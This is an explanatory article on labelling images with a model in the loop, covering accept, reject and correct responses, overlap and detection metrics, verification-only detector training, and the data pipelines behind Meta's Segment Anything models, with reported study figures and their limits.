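# Accepting, rejecting and correcting model predictions when labelling images: effects on label quality and on the trained model

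## What is labelling with a model in the loop, and what makes a label good?

Computer-vision models mostly learn from labelled images, which are pictures to which someone has attached the answer the model should give. Labelling with a model in the loop is a way to label images faster. A model trained on the labels gathered so far suggests labels for new images, people check the suggestions, and the developers retrain the model on the checked labels. They then repeat the process with the next batch of images.

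Labelling with a model in the loop is attractive because it can save time. *Best of both worlds* (Russakovsky, Li and Fei-Fei, 2015) reports that drawing one accurate box by hand takes 7 to 42 seconds and that an average indoor scene contains 23 objects, so drawing every box in one image would take about 3 to 16 minutes. In the paper's own tests with crowd workers, the gap between drawing and checking was more modest, with a median of 10.2 seconds to draw a box and 5.9 seconds to judge an existing one.

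Three kinds of label are common. A class label names what an image or object is ("dog"). A bounding box is an upright rectangle around one object, together with its class. A mask marks the exact pixels that belong to the object. A class is either right or wrong, but a box can be slightly off on any of its four sides, and a mask anywhere along the object's outline.

A *proposal* is a label that a model suggests and a person then reviews. *Assisted labelling* is any labelling in which the annotator sees a proposal, whereas *manual labelling* starts from the image alone.

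### One round of the loop

In *Iterative Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection* (2020), Adhikari and Huttunen describe the procedure as a short algorithm. The developers split the unlabelled images into batches. Annotators label the first batch, of about 50 images, by hand, and the developers use these seed labels to train a detector, a model that finds and names objects. For each later batch, the detector proposes boxes, annotators correct any errors, and the developers fine-tune the detector by training it further on the corrected batch.

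Seed labels are optional if a usable model already exists. *Feedback-driven object detection and iterative model improvement for accurate annotations* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2024) starts with a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and applies it to a farm robot's pictures of crop rows, ten at a time. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach on a much larger scale, used to train a Meta model of the same name that outlines every object matching a short phrase such as "striped cat". The first proposals came from an older Meta model paired with an off-the-shelf detector. People reviewed them until the team had 4.3 million image-phrase pairs to train SAM 3 on, and SAM 3 made the proposals from then on.

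Labelling with model proposals does not always involve a loop, though. *ECCV Caption* (2022) distinguishes single-turn work, in which people check a model's output once, from multi-turn work, in which people and models alternate and each learns from the other's labels.

How quickly a loop starts to help depends on the type of image. In *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in rounds of five images. On flowcharts, the detector's confidence stayed below the cut-off for the first five rounds, so annotators labelled the first 25 images by hand. The share of proposals they accepted unchanged then rose to nearly 100%, but they still had to supply roughly one label in five because the model had failed to identify those items correctly. On phone screenshots, acceptance rose from 0% to 77% over twenty rounds, and people were still completing 40.6% of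 the items at the end. Acceptance is measured as a share of the labels the model proposed, while completion is measured as a share of all the labels the dataset needed, so a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that a dataset is complete.

### What a reviewer can do with a proposal

A reviewer can accept a model's proposal, reject it, edit it, or add an object that the model left out. Accepting and rejecting, which leave the proposal as it is, are called *verification*, while editing and adding are called *correction*. The four responses differ a good deal in what a model can learn from them.

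| Response | What the learner gains | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | An example with this class and this extent | Whether the box is exact or merely passable |
| Reject | A counter-example: this label does not belong here | The right label, and whether class or extent was at fault |
| Edit | The right answer, and its distance from the proposal | Whether other objects lack a label |
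| Add | An example at a spot where the model had proposed nothing | Whether more objects remain |

A rejection gives the least information of these, although Papadopoulos and colleagues trained detectors from verification alone in *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (2016). The SAM 3 team designed its review to address the gaps in the right-hand column. Annotators first accept or reject each mask for its quality and its match to the phrase. Then, in a separate step, they check whether the masks cover every matching object in the image. Images that fail this check go to people who add, remove or edit masks.

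Regions that reviewers leave unchanged are harder to interpret. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, warns that the absence of a correction does not automatically mean acceptance. An error is recorded only if the reviewer looks at that part of the image, notices the mistake and marks it. A developer who trains on every untouched region as though a person had approved it assumes that the reviewer would have done all three for any error there. The model's proposal may also pull the reviewer's answer towards it, an effect known as *proposal bias*.

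### Crayons, active learning and self-training

The idea dates back to at least 2003, when *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, by Fails and Olsen, presented Crayons, a program for interface designers who knew nothing about image processing. To make software that could follow a hand, for example, a designer painted a few pixels as skin and a few as background, and Crayons trained a classifier on them. Training was meant to take one to three seconds. Crayons then overlaid the predicted class of every pixel on the picture, and the designer painted over the mistakes. Fails and Olsen called this a "paint, view, correct loop". Pixels that nobody had painted had no label, which avoids the problem of treating an uncorrected prediction as an approved one.

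Five people tested Crayons on four tasks. Every pixel of the test images had been classified by hand beforehand as a gold standard. Users reached 98% agreement with that standard in an average of 39 seconds for a laser spot and 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. Those who painted less between looks at the results finished sooner, though five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The general name for this cycle of training, viewing and correcting comes from a companion paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003).

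Crayons left users to decide which pixels to paint. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a later thesis from the same university, added guidance by testing seven techniques of *active learning*, in which the model selects the examples a person should label, often those with the least certain predictions. Active learning is a way to choose images or parts of them, while the loop concerns what happens to an image after it is chosen. A project can use either without the other. Zhang and colleagues fed their images in a fixed order, and Tenckhoff and colleagues deliberately left active learning out. The SAM 3 team used both, searching its image pool for cases where the current model failed and sending those for review.

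In *self-training*, the model labels new images and then trains on its own output, so nobody can reject a mistake before the model learns from it. One part of the SAM 3 training data comes close to this. A mature version of the pipeline produced 1.4 billion masks without human involvement, compared with 52 million in the high-quality set, to which people contributed.

Clicking on an object to improve its mask can leave the model unchanged, so the annotator's work doesn't help with the next image. Interactive tools that work this way don't form a loop, although they may appear to. Sporring therefore distinguishes refining the current mask from training a model for later use.

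### Right class, right extent, nothing left out

A label set can give an object the wrong class, give it the right class but a badly placed box or mask, or leave it unlabelled, which makes it a *missed object*. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) counted all three kinds of error in four widely used datasets. They had crowd workers label the images from scratch, with at least eleven people judging the class of each object. In the COCO validation images, which originally had 36,781 labelled objects, they found 16,219 missed objects, 7,736 misplaced boxes and only 254 wrong classes.

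These counts depend heavily on which objects are considered worth labelling. Penquitt and colleagues also labelled regions and groups that the original annotators had deliberately left out, so part of the gap comes from different conventions. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, missed objects in COCO fell to 2,685, fewer than the 3,497 misplaced boxes. Most of the missed objects in the full count were evidently small or doubtful. Wrong classes were rare in both counts.

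*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding a missed object requires a search of the whole image, whereas catching a wrong class or a bad box only requires someone to verify an existing label. The crowd workers in the 2015 tests also found the search harder. They correctly said no 93% of the time when asked whether a given box was good, but only 74% of the time when asked whether any objects of a class still lacked a box.

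### Measuring overlap

To score the extent of a label, researchers compare it with a *reference label*, which is the label they treat as correct and which ideally owes nothing to the model under study. Two measures of overlap dominate. For two regions A and B, where |A| is the area of A:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Dice is the shared area divided by the average size of the two regions. Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), so Dice is the larger number for any partial overlap. A Dice of 0.80 in one study therefore means the same overlap as an IoU of 0.67 in another.

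Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 33 pixels, overlap in a strip of 67 by 100, or 6,700 pixels. Together they cover 20,000 − 6,700 = 13,300 pixels. Their IoU is 6,700 / 13,300 = 0.50 and their Dice is 13,400 / 20,000 = 0.67. Detector evaluations usually count a box as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the reference box is at least 0.5. The shifted box therefore passes with a third of the object outside it, but shifting it one more pixel would lower the IoU to 0.49 and make it fail.

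Very different errors can have the same IoU. If the reference box is 100 by 100 pixels, a centred box of 71 by 71 pixels and one of 141 by 141 pixels both have an IoU of 0.50. Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022), in *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, showed such boxes to more than 70 people. At an IoU of 0.7 or below, participants clearly preferred boxes that were too large to boxes that were too small, and for objects with a front and a back they preferred a shifted box that covered the front. IoU is also hard to judge by eye. Russakovsky and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train annotators to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5, and set their target at 0.7.

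Object size also matters, because the same error in pixels lowers IoU more on a small object. Two careful annotators typically differ by about 5 pixels on each side of a box. On an object of 200 by 200 pixels, this gives an IoU of about 0.90. On a 20-pixel object, a box that extends 5 pixels too far on every side has an IoU of 0.44 and fails the test.

### Precision, recall and mAP

Overlap scores describe one box at a time. To score a whole set of boxes, researchers match them to the reference boxes and count the matches. *Precision* is the share of the boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real objects that have a correct box. If an image contains ten objects and a model proposes eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. A reviewer who can only accept or reject boxes can raise precision to 1 by rejecting the two bad ones, but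 recall stays at 0.60 until someone edits or adds a box. Many studies combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 for the original eight boxes.

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the user sets a cut-off below which boxes are discarded. Raising the cut-off tends to increase precision and reduce recall. *Average precision* summarises performance across all cut-offs for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve. Its mean over all classes, *mean average precision* (mAP), is the usual score for a detector on test images.

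### Agreement, accuracy and the trained model

Studies of assisted labelling report three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how much annotators agree, how close their labels are to a reference, and how well a model trained on the labels performs.

Agreement between annotators can be measured without reference labels. For *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children's behaviour, two annotators boxed faces and hands in the same frames. Over 8,492 matched pairs of boxes, the mean IoU was 0.81, and 85% of the pairs had an IoU of at least 0.5. The average excludes objects that only one annotator boxed, so *ChildGaze* reports a separate rate for missed instances. When annotators review model predictions, agreement can also hide errors, because two people who accept the same wrong prediction agree perfectly.

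Comparing labels with a reference is a stronger test, provided that the reference is sound. When experts searched 600 of the COCO images, they found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects. The new labels from Penquitt and colleagues, which were meant to be complete, still missed 6.1%. It also matters whether a study scores the model's boxes or the annotators' finished ones. Tenckhoff and colleagues report, as annotation quality, that mean IoU rose from 0.68 to 0.83 over their loop, but for the assisted condition they measured the model's boxes before annotators had edited them. The rise therefore shows that the model's proposals improved, but not how good the finished labels were.

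The more accurate of two sets of labels can go with the less accurate trained model. Sporring reviews a study in which five people outlined organoids, small lab-grown clusters of cells, with two assisted tools at the same speed. Labels made with CellPose scored 0.76 for segmentation accuracy, against 0.72 for μSAM. On test images, however, the trained models scored 0.42 for CellPose and 0.51 for μSAM. Label accuracy would have been a poor guide to the test result, though the labels alone may not explain the reversal because the tools are built on different models.

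A test score depends on the labels of the test images. If a detector finds an object that the annotators missed, the evaluation counts the detection as an error. Penquitt and colleagues replaced the original test labels with their own and found that detectors' scores changed considerably, while the ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same. An mAP computed on incomplete labels may therefore still show which of two detectors is better, but be a poor measure of how good either one is.

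## Can a detector be trained from yes-or-no answers alone?

A detector can be trained from yes-or-no answers alone, but it ends up somewhat weaker than one trained on drawn boxes. In the original experiment, *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, annotators only judged whether the boxes a model had found were right. The resulting detector scored 45% mAP, compared with 51% for the same detector trained on drawn boxes. Answering took 5.8 hours, while drawing the boxes would have taken 33 to 53 hours. Much of that saving depended on how slowly people drew boxes at the time.

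### The training procedure

At the start, the developers know what each image contains but not where. An image carries the label "dog", for instance, and the algorithm has to find the dog. Each round has three steps after an initial guess:

1. **Initial boxes.** A program outlines many candidate boxes in each image, and a classifier picks the one most likely to hold the dog.
2. **Verification.** An annotator sees the picked box and the class name, and answers yes if the box overlaps a dog with an IoU of at least 0.5.
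3. **Retraining.** The detector trains on accepted boxes only. Candidates that overlap an accepted box with an IoU below 0.5 serve as examples of background.
4. **New search.** In every image that still lacks an accepted box, the retrained detector scores the remaining candidates, and the best one goes to the annotator.

The only human input to the initial guess is the image labels. The classifier first trains on whole images, treating each as one large object. It then picks a box in each image and retrains on those boxes, repeating both steps until the boxes stop changing. A classifier tends to pick the same boxes it was trained on, so the researchers split the images into ten parts and searched each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. This method put a correct box in 43% of the images. Training the detector only on accepted boxes excludes most of the incorrect boxes in the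 other 57%.

### What the algorithm learns from a rejection

A rejection narrows the search, although it leaves the right location unknown. If an annotator correctly rejects a box, that box's IoU with the true box is below 0.5. The algorithm therefore deletes every candidate whose IoU with the rejected box is 0.5 or more, because none of them can be the true box. This is called *search-space reduction*.

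Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the rejected box is the same size but 40 pixels too far right. Their IoU is 60/140 = 0.43. A candidate 20 pixels too far right has an IoU of 80/120 = 0.67 with both boxes, so the algorithm deletes it even though an annotator would have accepted it. A candidate only 5 pixels too far right has an IoU of 65/135 = 0.48 with the rejected box, so the algorithm keeps it. The rule therefore deletes some acceptable boxes but keeps the best ones, unless the annotator rejected a correct box by mistake, in which case it deletes the true location.

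Papadopoulos and colleagues first tested the rule with simulated annotators, who answered from the dataset's existing boxes and made no mistakes. They measured *correct localisation*, the share of images in which the algorithm's box for a class has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object. When rejections had no effect on the search, correct localisation rose from 43% to 82% after an average of four checks per image. The final figure rose to 92% when the algorithm deleted just the rejected candidate, and to 95% when it deleted everything that overlapped that candidate. With either kind of deletion, the algorithm reached 82% after about two checks per image.

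A more detailed question narrows the search further. In a second version, annotators who rejected a box also said what was wrong with it:

| Answer | What the box contains | Where the algorithm searches next |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Part of the object and no background | Boxes that contain this one |
| Container | The whole object and some background | Inside this box |
| Mixed | Part of the object and some background | Boxes that partly overlap this one |
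| Missed | None of the object | Boxes that do not touch this one |

In simulation, this five-way question (yes plus the four errors) did best, with 96% correct localisation after 2.5 checks per image. With real annotators, it took longer than the yes/no question, at 7.7 hours in total against 5.8. A five-way answer took 2.4 seconds on average and a yes/no answer 1.6 seconds, so the totals correspond to about 11,600 and 13,000 answers. The five-way question therefore needed about a ninth fewer answers, but each one took 50% longer. Part of the difference in speed may come from the interface, since annotators pressed a key for yes or no but clicked on-screen buttons for the five options.

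### Results with human annotators

The experiment used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. The researchers excluded training images in which every object was cut off or marked as difficult, which left 3,550. Five annotators from their university learned the IoU criterion from examples, then saw all the images of one class in sequence. The algorithm looked for one box per class per image, so a picture with two dogs needed only one dog box.

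| Training labels | Annotation time | Correct localisation | mAP on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels only | No extra time | 43% | 27% |
| Yes/no answers | 5.8 hours | 83% | 45% |
| Five-way answers | 7.7 hours | 81% | 45% |
| Drawn boxes, same time as yes/no | 5.8 hours | Not applicable | 33% or 30% |
| Drawn boxes for all images | 33 or 53 hours | Not applicable | 51% |

The rows for drawn boxes have two figures because Papadopoulos and colleagues used two drawing speeds, 26 seconds per box without quality control and 42 seconds with it. At those speeds, an annotator can draw about 800 or 500 of the roughly 4,600 boxes in 5.8 hours. The verified set had far more usable examples, even though some were wrong.

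The drawing speeds came from crowd workers who had labelled a different dataset, and the verification speed came from five briefed people at a university. The reported six- to ninefold time saving therefore comes from comparing different annotators as well as different tasks.

On the full set of 5,011 training images, the gap between drawn and verified boxes was 5 points with the original neural network and 8 with a stronger one. The original network scored 50% with verified boxes and 55% with drawn ones, while the stronger network scored 58% and 66%. On the smaller set, the gap was 6 points for both networks, so the evidence that better models lose more from verified boxes is weak.

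The original network scored 57% when every object was boxed by hand, and using only one drawn box per class lowered that by just 2 points. PASCAL images contain few objects, though, and the drop could be larger in crowded scenes.

### Where the annotators went wrong

*We don't need no bounding-boxes* gives the share of incorrect judgements as 14.8% for yes and 8.5% for no, but does not define what these are percentages of. They probably mean that 14.8% of the yes answers and 8.5% of the no answers were wrong, which fits the other results. If about one accepted box in seven was bad, correct localisation could reach about 85%, and it reached 83%. If annotators had instead accepted 14.8% of all the bad boxes they saw, they would have made about 1,400 false acceptances among 4,600 objects, and correct localisation would have stayed near 70%.

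Annotators said no about twice as often as yes, so on the natural reading, the two percentages do not show the slight lean towards yes that the paper infers from them. About 680 of some 4,600 yes answers would be false acceptances, and about 720 of some 8,500 no answers would be false rejections.

Two other papers give better evidence of leniency. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) cites crowd experiments in which people accepted boxes with an IoU below 0.5. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), which describes a Google dataset of about 15 million boxes, reports on annotators learning to accept only boxes with an IoU above 0.7. In their first practice round, they accepted 15% of boxes that had almost no overlap with the object. After three rounds with regular feedback, they accepted fewer than 4% of boxes with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.6, and 98% of those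 between 0.8 and 0.9.

The five annotators in the 2016 experiment agreed on easy cases, where the IoU was below 0.25 or above 0.75. Near 0.5, one annotator tended to say no and two tended to say yes, and the average answer took 2.2 seconds instead of 1.6. Objects that filled less than a tenth of the image accounted for 48% of all errors.

### Why the errors did little harm, and what the test could not show

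Simulated annotators, who applied the 0.5 IoU rule perfectly, produced more correct boxes than human annotators did, but the detectors trained on the two sets had similar mAP. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that most of the wrong human answers were about boxes that roughly covered the object, and that a box with an IoU of 0.48 is about as useful for training a detector as one with 0.52.

The explanation is convincing for borderline errors, but the comparison does not measure the effect of loose boxes. Both the real and the simulated annotators accepted boxes that were only half right, so both detectors trained on them. The test score also used an IoU threshold of 0.5, so a detector that had learned to draw loose boxes would lose few points.

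A stricter score can reveal that kind of damage. In *Narrowing the Gap*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) had annotators redraw the boxes on 12,000 COCO images, requiring only that someone else could tell which object each box marked. They then trained one detector on the rough boxes and another on the originals. The rough boxes lowered average precision only from 39.2% to 38.4% when a detection needed an IoU of 0.5 to count, but from 23.3% to 20.7% when it needed 0.75. A second type of detector showed the same pattern. The errors in the rough boxes came from careless drawing and were mostly centred on zero. Errors in a model's boxes may all be in the same direction, which could make them harder to average out.

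The Open Images team found a more reassuring result with its stricter acceptance threshold of 0.7. Annotators redrew 1% of the verified boxes without seeing the originals. The verified boxes had a mean IoU of 0.77 with the redrawn ones, compared with 0.87 between boxes drawn by two different people for the same object. Detectors trained on the verified boxes differed by less than 0.001 mAP, on a scale from 0 to 1, from those trained on the redrawn boxes. The comparison left out objects for which verification had failed to produce a box.

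Neither experiment tested the effect of wrong image labels or missing objects in the training set. In the 2016 experiment, the annotators knew that every image contained the named class, and one correct box per image was enough.

### When verification is faster than drawing

Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation*, derived a rule for when to check a proposal and when to draw a box straight away. Let t_V be the time to verify a box, t_D the time to draw one, and p the probability that the annotator accepts the proposal. Drawing at once takes t_D. Verifying first always takes t_V, and with probability 1 − p the annotator then has to draw as well:

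expected time = t_V + (1 − p) × t_D

This is less than t_D when p × t_D is greater than t_V, so verifying first saves time if

p > t_V / t_D

With the 2016 figures, the break-even acceptance rate is 1.6/26, or about 6%, so showing proposals would save time even if annotators rejected fifteen out of every sixteen. The same threshold applies when people only verify and never draw. If every proposal has the same chance p of acceptance, getting an accepted box takes 1/p answers on average, or t_V / p seconds, which is less than t_D when p exceeds t_V / t_D. In the 2016 experiment, annotators actually spent roughly 4.6 seconds per object.

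In 2017, several of the same researchers introduced a much faster way to draw boxes, called *extreme clicking*. The annotator clicks the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points instead of dragging out a rectangle. This takes about 7 seconds per box, which raises the break-even rate considerably.

| Source of the times | Verify | Draw | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *We don't need no bounding-boxes* | 1.6 s | 26 s | 6% |
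| Konyushkova and colleagues, fast drawing | 1.8 s | 7.0 s | 26% |
| *The Open Images Dataset V4* | 3.5 s | 7.4 s | 47% |
| Russakovsky and colleagues | 5.9 s | 10.2 s | 58% |

In the Open Images project, annotators accepted 48% of the first detector's top-scoring boxes and 70% of the final detector's. After a rejection, the system showed another box, up to four in all, but some objects never got an acceptable one. Including the time spent on rejected boxes, each accepted box took 8.5 seconds, or about 2.4 answers, which is an overall acceptance rate of 41%, just below break-even. The team had made 1.5 million boxes by verification when it switched to extreme clicking, which took about as long, was easier to deploy and gave more accurate boxes. Annotators drew the other 13.1 million training boxes.

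In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues reported average times of 6.29 to 11.59 seconds per box, depending on the dataset. These figures combine accepting, correcting and drawing, so they do not establish the ratio.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats an accepted box and a drawn box as equally good. Annotators who accept anything above an IoU of 0.5 work faster partly because they settle for looser labels, and raising the standard to 0.7 lowers the acceptance rate. The rule also has no term for mistakes, so a false acceptance counts as a quick success even though it puts a bad label into the dataset.

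The times are averages too, and people take longest over borderline boxes, which a partly trained detector may produce often. Verification also works less well on small objects. In *Training object class detectors with click supervision* (2017), Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues simulated verification on COCO, which has smaller objects than PASCAL, using the error rates of real annotators. They compared it with an even simpler task, in which two people each click on the centre of the object and the algorithm works out the box. With 250 hours of annotation for each method, the share of correctly placed boxes was 16 percentage points lower with verification, and the resulting detector's mAP was 4 points lower.

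The rule also leaves out the extra time and effort of using a more complicated tool. In a user test for *Flexible image analysis for law enforcement agencies with deep neural networks* (2024), labelling by hand took 3.6 seconds per object. With a tool that could retrain its detector, labelling took 6.7 seconds before any retraining and 9.6 seconds afterwards. Users gave the version with retraining a usability score of 72, against 92 for the version without it, mainly because the extra option made the tool more complex. The tool was slower than labelling by hand even before retraining, so poor proposals cannot fully explain the slowdown.

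Finally, the rule covers only the choice between accepting a box and drawing a new one. If annotators can also adjust boxes, dragging one side of a nearly correct box into place takes less work than rejecting it or starting again.

### Choosing between verifying and drawing

An annotator is more likely to accept a proposed box for a large cat on a plain sofa than for a small potted plant in a cluttered room, which may need many proposals. Konyushkova and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict p, the probability of acceptance, for each box from features such as the detector's confidence, the size of the box and the class. Their algorithm shows the annotator the boxes whose predicted p is above t_V / t_D, the time to verify a box divided by the time to draw one. It starts with the most likely box and asks the annotator to draw one if they reject them all.

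They also proved that no other sequence is faster on average, provided the predicted probabilities are right. Adding one more check before drawing matters only if the annotator has rejected all the earlier boxes. The check then takes t_V and saves t_D with probability p, so it helps exactly when p exceeds t_V / t_D. Showing the most likely boxes first is best because an early acceptance makes the remaining checks unnecessary.

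The researchers tested this on PASCAL VOC 2007 with simulated annotators. The weak detector was trained on image labels alone, and the strong one on 16,000 boxes from another PASCAL dataset. The table gives the average seconds per box with fast drawing and the acceptance rates these times imply for the first box shown.

| Detector and required IoU | First box accepted | Always draw | Verify once, then draw | Adaptive choice |
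|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, 0.7 | 17% | 7.00 s | 7.62 s | 6.81 s |
| Weak, 0.5 | 39% | 7.00 s | 6.05 s | 5.86 s |
| Strong, 0.7 | 76% | 7.00 s | 3.45 s | 3.42 s |
| Strong, 0.5 | 90% | 7.00 s | 2.50 s | 2.73 s |

The weak detector's 17% acceptance rate is below the break-even rate of 26%, so checking its boxes wastes time. When drawing took 25.5 seconds, the break-even rate was only 7%, and checking one box first cut the average to 23.0 seconds. Checking more boxes can be very slow: with the weak detector, an IoU of 0.7 and fast drawing, showing every available box before asking for a drawing took 31.8 seconds per object. The adaptive method was faster than always drawing in every setting, but it was often only slightly faster than checking one box first, and it was slower than checking one box with the strong detector at an IoU of 0.5.

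In a further test, the detector was retrained as labels accumulated. The simulated annotators drew all the boxes in the first batch and most of those in the second, then verified more as the detector improved. Overall, 56% of the boxes came from verification and 44% from drawing, and a detector trained on them reached 98% of the mAP obtained with the original boxes. The annotators in these tests never made mistakes and took a fixed time for each type of task. Konyushkova and colleagues left varying answer times and the cost of switching between tasks to future work.

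### Tests with later detectors

Later studies have mostly combined yes/no answers with some drawing. In *DeLR*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 5% of the PASCAL images and looked at its confident boxes on the rest. Only 53.2% of these boxes had an IoU above 0.7 with a real object. But when the location was right, the class was right 94.9% of the time, so annotators could spend most of their effort on location. The study's simulated annotators accepted boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7, discarded those below 0.3 and redrew the ones in between.

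This method and full labelling of whole images had the same annotation time budget. With images and boxes chosen at random, the mixed answers gave an mAP of 67.0% by the last round, against 58.3% for full labelling. The calculation assumed 35 seconds to draw a box and 1.6 seconds to verify one, so the break-even rate was below 5%. The advantage would probably be smaller if drawing a box took 7 seconds.

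*DeLR* also simulated imperfect judgement by adding a random amount to the IoU thresholds, and mAP barely changed. The random amount was never negative, so the simulated annotators could become stricter about accepting a box but not more lenient. The test therefore does not cover the false acceptances that real annotators make.

*ALWOD* (2023) used a newer, transformer-based detector and let annotators pick the right boxes from several proposals. They also corrected the class where necessary, marked whether each box was precise, and drew a box only if none of the proposals fitted. This took about 2 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds for extreme clicking. With 5% of the PASCAL training images labelled this way, and only image labels for the rest, the detector reached an average precision of 68.0% at an IoU of 0.5. In more recent work, such as *Generative Verification* (2026), a model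 answers the yes/no question instead of an annotator.

*DeLR* names training from yes/no answers alone as a goal for future research, since redrawing boxes was still the slowest step in its method. It also lists missed objects as an unsolved problem, because the method discards low-confidence boxes before anyone sees them.

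## What changes when annotators correct predictions instead of rejecting them?

Correcting a prediction gives the model the right answer instead of only ruling out a wrong one. It takes longer than answering yes or no, because the annotator has to find and fix each error. Whether it is faster than labelling by hand depends mostly on how good the predictions are, and in several studies the first rounds were slower.

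### What an edit adds to the training data

Corrections can teach a model a labelling convention as well as supply the right answer. *Cellpose 2.0* (Pachitariu and Stringer, 2022) describes a program that outlines cells in microscope images. Its original model ignored nuclei with no visible cell body around them, probably because the people who labelled its training images had done the same. An annotator who wanted these nuclei included had to draw 82 objects on the first image but, after the model was retrained, only 32 on the second. Rejections could not have taught the model this rule, because it had proposed nothing for those nuclei.

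Programs differ in whether they train on the parts of an image that the annotator leaves unedited. In Cellpose, the annotator finishes the whole image, and every outline left unchanged enters the training set as correct. In *RootPainter3D* (Smith, Petersen and colleagues, 2021), a physician outlining hearts in CT scans paints red where the model missed part of the heart and green where it included too much. The model trains only on the painted areas, as in Crayons. The finished outline is still the model's prediction with the painted changes applied, so it keeps any error the physician overlooked.

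Checking a mask for errors takes time even when it has none. Sporring reviews a 2019 experiment by Benenson and colleagues in which 100 full-time annotators corrected masks over three rounds, with up to four clicks per round. Deciding that a mask needed no clicks took about four seconds. The average time per round rose from 10.8 to 11.9 seconds, which fits the idea that small errors are harder to find.

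### Fixing one mask or training the model

Corrective clicks often improve the current mask without changing the model. Even when corrections do change the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), the benefit may not carry over to later images. BIFSeg, a 2018 tool for medical scans that Sporring reviews, adjusts its network to fit one scan at a time. Given the same starting masks and corrective scribbles, it reached a Dice score of 0.875 on tumour cores, compared with 0.859 for a standard refinement method, but the gain applies only to the current scan. MultiverSeg (2025) reuses finished images and their masks without retraining, by giving them to the network as examples alongside each new image.

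### Segment Anything

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) combines both uses of an edit. It returns a mask when someone clicks on an object, and its developers trained later versions on the masks that annotators finished with its help. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, describe three stages:

| Stage | Work done by annotators | Times retrained | Time per mask | Masks per image |
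|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted-manual | Click on objects and refine the masks | 6 | 34 s, falling to 14 s | 20, rising to 44 |
| Semi-automatic | Add objects to images that already have some masks | 5 | 34 s | 44, rising to 72 |
| Fully automatic | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | About 100 |

In the assisted-manual stage, professional annotators clicked on points inside and outside an object, and SAM immediately drew a mask in the browser. The annotators could then refine the mask with a brush and an eraser. They labelled the most prominent objects first, and the team encouraged them to move to the next image once a mask took more than 30 seconds. SAM was first trained on public datasets, and the team then retrained it on only the new masks. This stage produced 4.3 million masks in 120,000 images.

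For the semi-automatic stage, the team trained a detector with a single class, "object", on those masks. The detector found likely objects, the software filled in the high-confidence masks, and annotators then labelled whatever was missing. They added 5.9 million masks in 180,000 images, or about 33 per image.

In the fully automatic stage, SAM received a grid of 1,024 points on each image and predicted masks for every point. Software kept the stable masks with high confidence scores and removed duplicates. This produced 1.1 billion masks in 11 million images.

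Time per mask returned to 34 seconds because the software had already handled the easy objects, leaving annotators the difficult ones, and because the average leaves out the automatic masks. The slower time does not mean that the model had become worse, and time per mask is a poor measure of progress when the mix of objects changes.

The earlier fall from 34 to 14 seconds is also hard to attribute to retraining alone, because the team moved to a larger network during that stage and the annotators presumably improved with practice. Mintun and colleagues calculate that 14 seconds is 6.5 times faster than mask drawing for COCO, but the two times come from different annotators, images and tools.

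### SAM 2 and its frame-by-frame check

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to video, where an annotator has to mark the same object in frame after frame. The resulting series of masks is called a *masklet*. The researchers collected masklets in three phases.

In Phase 1, annotators used the original SAM, a brush and an eraser to mask the object separately in each frame, at six frames per second of video. In Phase 2, they masked it in one frame and an early version of SAM 2 extended the mask to the other frames. If the mask was wrong in a later frame, the annotator made a new one there and ran the model again from that frame. In Phase 3, the full SAM 2 used stored information about the object from other frames, so annotators could often repair a mask with one or two clicks. The team retrained the model twice during Phase 2 and five times during Phase 3.

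| Phase | Time per frame | Frames edited | Clicks per clicked frame | Masks that match Phase 1 | Small masks that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 s | 100% | 4.80 | Reference | Reference |
| 2 | 7.4 s | 23% | 3.61 | 86.4% | 71.3% |
| 3 | 4.5 s | 19% | 2.68 | 89.1% | 72.8% |

Phase 3 was 8.4 times faster than Phase 1, mostly because many frames needed no editing. If all the time in Phase 3 was spent on edited frames, each one took about 24 seconds (4.5 / 0.19), compared with 37.8 in Phase 1. Editing a frame therefore became about 1.6 times faster, and only about a fifth as many frames needed editing.

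To check quality, Ravi and colleagues compared masks from the later phases with Phase 1 masks of the same objects, counting a match if the IoU was above 0.75. In Phase 3, all the large masks matched, but more than a quarter of the small ones did not. IoU is stricter on small objects, so some of these mismatches may be ordinary differences between annotators. The comparison does not include the match rate between two people who both used the Phase 1 method, which would show how many mismatches are ordinary. SAM also helped to make the Phase 1 masks, so they are not fully manual.

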